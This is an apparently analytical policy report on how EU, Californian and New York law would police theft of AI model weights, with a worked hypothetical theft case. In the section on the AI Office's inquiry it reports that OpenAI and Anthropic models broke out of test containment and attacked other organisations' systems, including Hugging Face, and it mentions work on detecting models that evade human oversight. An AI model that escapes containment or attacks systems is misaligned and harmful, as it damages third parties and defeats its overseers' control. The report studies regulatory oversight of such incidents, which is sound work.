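Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a required measure, and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum, of 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore requests for information or refuse access to a model. Those figures may come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

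The difference matters because a developer with terrible security might pay less by hiding the evidence if withholding it carried a lower maximum fine. With a single maximum, refusing to hand over access logs could bring as large a fine as the bad security itself. The actual fines would probably differ, since the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of each violation. The article also refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them.

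The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that took care may still breach Article 55, but the Commission cannot fine it. On fines, the European rule is therefore closer to the American standard of reasonable care than the wording of the security duty suggests. To prove negligence, the Commission would need to show which precaution the developer should have taken and why it should have known to take it.

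Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings cite, with other parties' secrets removed, but normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a large company protects its networks, although the developer will usually have been discussing the problem with the Office for months.

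The European Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The time limit could protect a developer if a theft goes unnoticed for years. If a company fixes a serious flaw in 2027 and nobody discovers until 2033 that a spy had used it, the Commission will be too late to fine the company unless it had already been investigating.

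### Review by the EU's judges

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* makes all Commission decisions under the Act, not only fines, subject to review by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A developer would normally bring its case in the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, and could appeal to the higher court on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

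The judges have the most freedom over the size of a fine, which they can raise as well as cut, so a company that appeals risks paying more. They are usually more cautious about technical judgements. In the *Tetra Laval* merger case of 2005, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic matters, but held that courts must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. If judges took the same approach to security, they would examine the Commission's evidence that a developer should have expected a foreign intelligence service to target it, rather than decide that question themselves. They might annul a decision that relied on a general fear of spies.

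The first court ruling may well be about the Office's access rather than whether a developer's security is adequate. A developer that receives a demand to open its hosting infrastructure could go to court immediately, arguing that Article 92 covers only the model. The judges would then have to decide how much of the company the Office can examine, possibly years before they are asked about adequacy.

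## The AI Office's first requests and its expertise

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to demand information, the AI Office used that power for the first time. It sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, and some of the questions concerned theft. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their tests. By early December it had announced no finding against either company, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers such tests.

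### The August requests

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Above all, it wanted to know how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

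In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen summed up the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Constantin also reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the Office's group of independent experts, that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Office therefore asked about theft and containment under one heading, although they probably fall under different duties in the Act.

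A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Far fewer may have had to explain how they prevent theft, because Euractiv links the figure of 30 to questions about copyright and reports that the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been talking closely with some of them.

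Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies. A question about theft would matter little to a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its best model.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls this title misleading because the requests were not so simple. He writes that the Office was very cooperative before August and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

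The title may also have a legal meaning. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that didn't answer the first. But the AI Act does not mention two stages, so a company that ignored the first request would risk a fine.

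The more specific the Office's questions were, the more it will learn about weight security. If it asked only how companies prevent theft, signatories of the Code of Practice could send much the same description they already provide in their Model Reports. It would learn more from a company's registry of every copy of its weights, or from the results of the last attempt to break in. Virkkunen has not said publicly whether the Office asked for such records.

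### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said that its own models had got into the systems of three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Anthropic, like OpenAI, had failed to contain its models, but nobody had stolen its weights.

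Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

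The Office asked the companies about every time their models had breached containment, whether these breaches affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the Scientific Panel contributed questions. Asking about every breach was sensible because it covered escapes the Office did not know about. The Office can also check OpenAI's answer against the more than 80 losses of control the company reported to California's Attorney General.

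Panel members had met Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, they warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported. This warning is the closest any EU body has come to a public opinion on whether developers' security is good enough. But the account is second-hand and does not specify which companies the experts meant or which practices they found inadequate.

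OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the October requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

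McNeil reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Interviews would help because investigators could ask an engineer about a weakness that no document mentions. But the Act doesn't expressly give the Commission the power to require interviews, so an engineer could probably refuse.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, an unofficial copy of the law. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply because their models escaped during tests.

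Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. The Act's definitions support him on that point. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or uses it itself, for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack other organisations.

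An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing argument, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

That comparison is a good reason for someone to hold the developer responsible, but it does not show that the legislators gave that job to the AI Office. Article 2(8) has no exception for tests that go wrong. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions hardly covers an escape, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose.

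The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. It would be hard to see why legislators included that word if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, and that the definition excludes unreleased ones.

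Which models escaped may also matter. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it could not easily claim that the test took place before Sol reached the market. The exemption would better fit a model that OpenAI had never released. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Companies sometimes notify regulators as a precaution, but the notification makes it a little harder to argue that the Act never applied.

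Virkkunen went further than the unnamed official, saying in an October interview that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). If the Commission fines either company, the EU's judges will probably have to decide which reading of the Act is right.

Their answer would also matter for stolen weights. On Scannell's reading, a thief could copy a finished model a week before its release without the developer having breached the Act's security duty. The unnamed official's reading would not help much, because a theft from an American data centre has no effect on the EU market until someone uses the copy. California's SB 53, by contrast, specifically covers unreleased weights.

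Where released and unreleased weights share defences, the Office could still treat the theft as evidence that the company's released models were badly protected.

### How many people the Office has

After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen told Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

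A month later, Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. This is probably the same unit, counted on a different date or in a different way. At the end of July, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

The unit has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August, though other staff presumably handle the copyright questions. That number is less worrying for weight security, because only a few companies have models that a foreign government would try hard to steal. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six inside OpenAI. The unit could send teams of that size to several developers, but it would then have few people left for its other work. New York and California have even fewer staff dedicated to their AI laws.

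### How many of them know information security

Virkkunen's reply to Parliament included the only official description of the staff's skills: most have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That is encouraging, but cybersecurity experience could mean testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer, or assessing whether someone could break into the developer's computers and copy the model. Someone good at the first may never have reviewed a company's access controls or investigated a disloyal administrator.

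The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for renewable two-year terms, and most of them work in universities. The European Commission's description of the panel lists "cyber offence risks" and "provider cybersecurity" as separate fields. Provider cybersecurity is one of eight fields, and most of the others concern what models can do, how people might misuse them, and how to measure and reduce the risks.

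At least two of the panel's members have long experience in information security. Vincent Lenders has led the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre, and Haralambos Mouratidis is a professor who studies how to design secure software. The best-known members are mostly AI specialists, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four levels of audit assurance, is also a member.

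The panel's recent work has the same emphasis. At its meeting on 23 November, members discussed evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The security of model weights could come under cyber risk, but the European Commission does not list it separately.

Some members also come from organisations that work with the companies under investigation. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. They know better than most what to ask after a model escapes, but their ties to assessors that depend on developers for access could make them cautious. Members have to declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. It has not named the members who contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

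Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Office's lead scientific adviser and sits on the panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes his field as the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, which is more useful for containment than for judging whether a bribed engineer could steal the weights.

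The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its staff recognise signs that a model is evading human oversight. Their contracts concern loss of control, and METR could now be advising the Commission on that subject while also working inside Anthropic, one of the companies the Commission is questioning. Nothing suggests that METR is involved in the inquiry, and the Commission would be wise to keep it out.

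#### What ENISA could add

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the most obvious source of people who understand attackers. Pisonero Hernández reports that the agency supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, along with that department's cybersecurity unit. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

ENISA publishes regular reviews of who attacks European organisations and how. These could help answer the hardest question in the Code of Practice, which is whether a developer should have "expected" an attack by a foreign intelligence service. But ENISA is not an intelligence agency, so it relies largely on published information and what national authorities choose to share. Those authorities may be reluctant to hand over their best evidence about foreign spies.

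The EU's security specialists also have to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks. Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce ways to exploit software flaws in minutes or hours, for a fraction of what human experts cost. Defending against such attacks takes many of the same skills as checking an AI developer's network, and politicians are likely to consider it more urgent.

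| Source of expertise | Size | Known specialism |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | Over 40 in June 2026; 36 in a July report | Technical, "particularly in cybersecurity" |
| Staff added from July | 38 | Monitoring AI companies |
| Scientific Panel | 60 part-time advisers | Eight fields, including provider cybersecurity |
| Lead scientific adviser | 1 | Verification and control of AI systems |
| Outside contractors, including METR | Not public | Loss of control |
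| ENISA | A separate EU agency | Cybersecurity in general |

The Office could therefore probably recognise a developer that lacks basic protections, such as a second login step for administrators. It has given much less evidence that it could judge defences against a foreign intelligence service. It could appoint security testers as independent experts for an evaluation, but its own staff would still have to decide what the testers examine and whether to believe the results.

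### Critics and the Commission's reply

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts wrote an open letter asking the Commission to expand its enforcement team from a reported 36 people to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article about the letter, predicts that a team of 36 will act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

Complaints would be a poor guide to the security of model weights, except those from employees, who can use the Office's confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Having 160 people would not necessarily solve the problem either, because ten experienced security testers would do more for this duty than 100 extra specialists in copyright or model evaluation.

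The Commission has two advantages when supervising online platforms under the Digital Services Act that it lacks under the AI Act. It can charge the largest platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, which gives it money for staff beyond the general EU budget. It also has a dedicated research centre, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, to help it inspect platforms' systems.

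Even with that support, cases against platforms have been slow. The Commission sent a request for information to X, Elon Musk's social network, in October 2023, opened formal proceedings two months later, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, it would end in late 2028. By then the company would probably have replaced the models and many of the defences in dispute.

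*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen has publicly answered that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and is "well equipped" to deal with the safety and security of very capable models. The August requests support her on pace, since the Office sent them within a month of getting its powers. Her best evidence on expertise is the reply to Parliament about technical backgrounds, but it did not include the number of staff who had ever defended a company's network or tried to break into one.

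## A worked case: one theft of model weights judged by each body

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a criminal group takes over a contractor's laptop and uses his account to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion and spent $400 million on computing power to train the model. It is based in California, and some of its researchers worked on the model in New York. It also sells older models in Europe, where it has signed the Code of Practice. As far as anyone knows, the thieves have not used the model, and nobody is hurt.

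The contractor had needed the weights for a one-week repair in January. One employee approved his access, which should have ended on 18 January, but nobody revoked it. The storage system logged the copying, but nobody saw the log until an engineer came across it on 22 March. Suppose also that Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047, so that an auditor checks the developer every January.

### What the developer promised

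The invented developer's frontier AI framework uses security promises from Anthropic. The first four in the table come from plans that Anthropic called "non-binding" when it published them in October 2024 and that it still shows on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The last two come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes security controls.

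| Promise | Could an outsider check it? | Did the invented developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Implement multi-party authorization" to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" | Yes, from approval records | No: one employee approved the access |
| "Grant temporary access" with the fewest permissions needed | Yes, if each approval has an end date | No: the access was six weeks out of date |
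| "Require hardware authentication device prompt, justification and employee approval" | Yes, from login and approval records | Yes: the contractor had used his security key before the thieves took over |
| "Conduct manual monitoring of access to model weights" | Partly: it sets no interval | Disputed: someone looked after three weeks |
| "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of critical AI development | Partly: one log is easy to find, but a missing one is not | Probably: the log of the copying existed |
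| "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Hardly: it means comparing whole security programmes over time | Experts could disagree |

Even the checkable promises can be disputed. The developer could argue that one employee's approval was enough because the third promise requires only "employee approval". The attorney general would answer that one person's approval cannot be "multi-party". The promise of temporary access sets no time limit, but the contractor's approval form does, so the violation is easy to prove.

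An attorney general could not use these sentences against Anthropic in the same way. Anthropic said that it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The policy describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The invented developer has no such defence, because it put all six promises in the framework that SB 53 requires.

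### When each body would learn of the theft

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have given the developer until 25 March, 72 hours after the engineer's discovery, to tell the state's Attorney General about the theft. Under the bill's final text, a theft of weights is reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties, even if nobody has been hurt. A developer that had not finished testing the model might argue that it did not yet know whether the theft increased that risk. The auditor would probably hear of the theft only at the next audit, in January 2028.

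Under SB 53, California's Attorney General may never be told of the theft, because a theft without injury is not reportable. The legislature chose this limit deliberately. A State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment narrowing some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under that definition, the developer would have to report this theft to California by 6 April and to New York by 25 March.

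Without a report, the states depend on someone at the company to tell them about the theft. SB 53 probably protects the engineer who found the record, since her job includes managing the risk of such incidents. It probably does not protect the contractor, because the special protections in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) cover an "employee". SB 1047 defined that word to also include contractors who worked on the risk of critical harm. That definition would have covered a contractor on the security team, but might not have covered one who maintained storage.

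The AI Office should have a report by 27 March, five days after the discovery. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on safety and security, commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The developer might object that the AI Act does not cover a model still in development, but waiting until release to report the theft would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

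The Office could also learn of the theft from an updated report on one of the developer's older models. A signatory must update a model's report if something has materially undermined the report's argument that the risks are acceptable, and one example in the Code is a serious incident involving "a similar model". If the same weak access controls protect a model already on sale, the developer would struggle to argue that the theft doesn't affect that model's report. It might still say that the stolen model is too advanced to be similar.

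### How each would judge the developer

Both attorneys general would start from the developer's framework, which could probably be the same document for both states if it is detailed enough for New York. Each could then allege the same two violations: access that only one person approved, and access that nobody ended.

New York would also have to show that the model has a connection to the state. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". The act covers the stolen model because of the researchers in New York. If the developer had trained it entirely elsewhere and not yet used it in New York, the state's Attorney General would have no case under the act, even if the company had its headquarters in Manhattan.

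The SB 1047 auditor would probably find that the developer broke its own protocol and that its protections were unreasonable. The auditor could find the protections unreasonable without deciding how well a company must defend itself against foreign spies, because closing the account on time takes almost no effort and would have stopped this group from using it. The three weeks before anyone noticed would be harder to judge. The auditor would need to know how often competent security teams review such records and how many false alarms they handle.

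The AI Office would ask whether the developer was adequately protected against the attackers described in its Security Goal. Under the Code, that goal must cover a team of about ten professionals who spend up to €1 million and start with no access to the company. The thieves began as outsiders, but investigators may never learn the group's size or budget. If it had 30 members and spent €5 million, the developer could argue that the group fell outside that category, and the Office would have to show that the developer should have expected such a group anyway.

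The Code's listed measures would not settle the matter. They require the developer to check at least every six months who can access the weights, but the contractor's access was only seven weeks old, so the developer could have followed that measure and still left the account open. The developer might also argue that it deserves the benefit of the doubt as a signatory, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the developer must also meet its Security Goal. The Office's best argument is that a company whose goal includes stopping professional criminals should not leave access to its newest model open for six weeks after anyone needed it.

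### Evidence and expertise

The framework, the approval form and the access log would prove most of the states' case. A lawyer could compare them without help from a security specialist. But an attorney general would first need enough information to justify a subpoena, and the engineer's report could provide it.

If the developer had trained its model on rented computers, SB 1047 would have provided an independent source of evidence. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to keep a record of the internet address, date and time of each access by such customers. The Attorney General could have asked for these records and compared them with the developer's logs. This would have helped if the thieves had altered the developer's logs, but it would have revealed little about copying from a storage system elsewhere.

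The AI Office would have no Model Report for the stolen model, but it would have reports for the older models, including their Security Goals and defences. Under the Code, those reports must also include any available report from an outside security review, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk, so the Office could ask who decided that automatic checks for expired access were unnecessary. To judge the answer, it would need people who had run security for a large network.

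| Body | Learns of the theft | Standard | Best evidence | Expertise needed | Can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 auditor | January 2028 | Reasonable protection, and the developer's own protocol | Unredacted approvals, logs and security plans | Security engineers | Nothing; recommends changes, and the Attorney General can sue |
| California Attorney General, under SB 53 | Only from an employee, a leak or the company | The developer's own framework | Framework, approval form and access log, by subpoena | Lawyers; engineers to argue about severity | Nothing directly; asks a court for a penalty |
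| New York Attorney General | As in California, unless DIGIT requires a report | The developer's own framework | The same records | The same | Nothing directly; asks a court for a penalty |
| AI Office | By 27 March 2027 | Adequate protection | Incident report, older Model Reports, formal requests | Security engineers and people who know the attackers | Fixes, under certain conditions; the Commission can fine |

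### The largest possible penalties

| Law | Calculation | Ceiling | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of $400 million | $40 million | The violation causes a theft of property or another listed harm, or is an imminent threat to public safety |
| SB 53 | 2 × $1 million | $2 million | The court counts two broken promises as two violations |
| RAISE Act | $1 million + $3 million | $4 million | The court treats the second broken promise as a later violation |
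| EU AI Act | 3% of €20 billion | €600 million | The Act covers the unreleased model, and the developer broke it intentionally or negligently |

The SB 1047 figure depends on whether model weights are property, a word the bill does not define. A court would probably decide that they are, because they are valuable files that the company keeps secret. The developer might also argue that it was the victim of the theft and should not pay for losing its own property. The bill's wording favours the state on that point, because it refers to bodily harm to "another human" but to "theft or misappropriation of property" without requiring that the property belong to somebody else.

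The state would also have to prove that a violation caused the theft. This is fairly easy for the open account, because the thieves could not have used it on 1 March if someone had closed it on 18 January. The missing second approval is weaker evidence, since a second employee would probably have approved a genuine repair. If a court nevertheless found two violations and treated one as "subsequent", the penalty for that one could reach 30 percent of the computing bill, or $120 million, bringing the maximum total to $160 million.

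In New York, the developer would argue that two breaches in one lawsuit cannot count as a first violation and a later one. If it won that argument, the maximum penalty would fall to $2 million, the same as California's.

A false denial would raise the maximum state penalties. Suppose the developer publishes a statement in April that it has followed its framework throughout, although its managers know about the open account. The maximum would rise by $1 million in California, to $3 million, and by $3 million in New York, to $7 million. The company would have a defence if its spokesperson had good reason to believe the statement.

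The European fine could be as high as €600 million, which is more than the cost of the computing power used to train the model, while California's maximum of $2 million is half a percent of that cost. But a first offence that hurt nobody would probably bring a much smaller European fine, and the objection about unreleased models could reduce it to zero.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Changed fact | SB 1047 auditor | California and New York | AI Office |
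|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service recruits the contractor | Still finds violations; the penalty becomes harder to win | No change | Harder to prove negligence beyond the open account |
| The framework is vague | Finds a further violation | California's case probably fails; New York might win $1 million | No change |
| The model is already on sale | Little change | No change in California; New York's law clearly applies | Much stronger case |
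| Weak controls, but no theft | Still finds violations; probably no penalty | Same ceilings, probably smaller penalties | Still a possible breach, but harder to discover |

#### A state attacker

The states' case would be the same if a foreign intelligence service had paid the contractor to copy the weights, because the developer would still have broken its promises about approval and time limits. The thief's identity would matter if the framework promised only to stop certain attackers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from its ASL-3 security standard. A company with that exclusion in its SB 53 framework, and no specific promises about access, could lose its weights to a bribed contractor without breaking its promises.

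The exclusion would be harder to use in Europe. A Security Goal must cover insider threats, so the Office could reject one that left out bribed contractors. But the developer could argue that the service would have found another employee even if the contractor's account had been closed. The same argument would weaken the case for a penalty under SB 1047, because the state would have to show that the violation caused the theft.

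An attorney general could not rely on a company's recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in making new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to withstand most routine state hacking. But it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

#### A vaguer framework

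Suppose the framework states only that the developer "limits access to model weights to appropriate staff and monitors for threats". The contractor had a legitimate job in January, and the system recorded the copying. California would have to argue that he was no longer "appropriate staff" by March. That argument is possible, but much less certain to succeed than pointing to an expired approval. New York could also allege that the framework lacks the detail the RAISE Act requires, which would be a single violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

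The auditor would not change its opinion of the developer's security, but could add that the protocol was too vague to check. The AI Office would still receive the unredacted description of the defences in the developer's Model Reports, even if the public framework left details out.

#### A model already on sale

If customers can already use the model over the internet but the weights remain secret, the developer can no longer argue to the AI Office that the Act does not apply yet. The Office would also have the report on the model, and could compare the defences it describes with the ones the thieves got past. This is the only change to the case that makes the €600 million ceiling more realistic.

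Whether the model had been released makes little difference under California law, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, in which case there would be nothing to steal. SB 53 requires a framework to cover "unreleased model weights", and the weights of a model that customers can use but not download are still unreleased in the ordinary sense. Even if a court read the phrase more narrowly, the developer would have to keep any promises in its framework that covered the weights of all its models. Under SB 1047, a senior officer would also have signed a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's release, and the Attorney General could have compared that statement with the auditor's findings.

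#### Weak controls without a theft

Now suppose the engineer finds the open account on 22 March and nobody has misused it. The two promises are still broken, so the maximum penalties stay at $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. A court would probably set a much smaller penalty, since the amount depends on severity. The states would again find out only if an employee told them.

The auditor would report the same failures in January 2028. But the $40 million penalty would require an imminent threat to public safety, and a closed account no longer poses one. The Attorney General could still ask a judge to order better controls if the problem seemed likely to return and cause serious harm.

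In Europe, a developer must protect its model adequately whether or not a theft occurs, but it has to file the five-day report only if one does. The Code lists "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but did not, among the possible reasons for updating a Model Report. The developer would have to update an older model's report only if it had good reason to think that the open account seriously undermined its safety argument. A company that regarded the account as a clerical mistake would probably close it without telling anyone.
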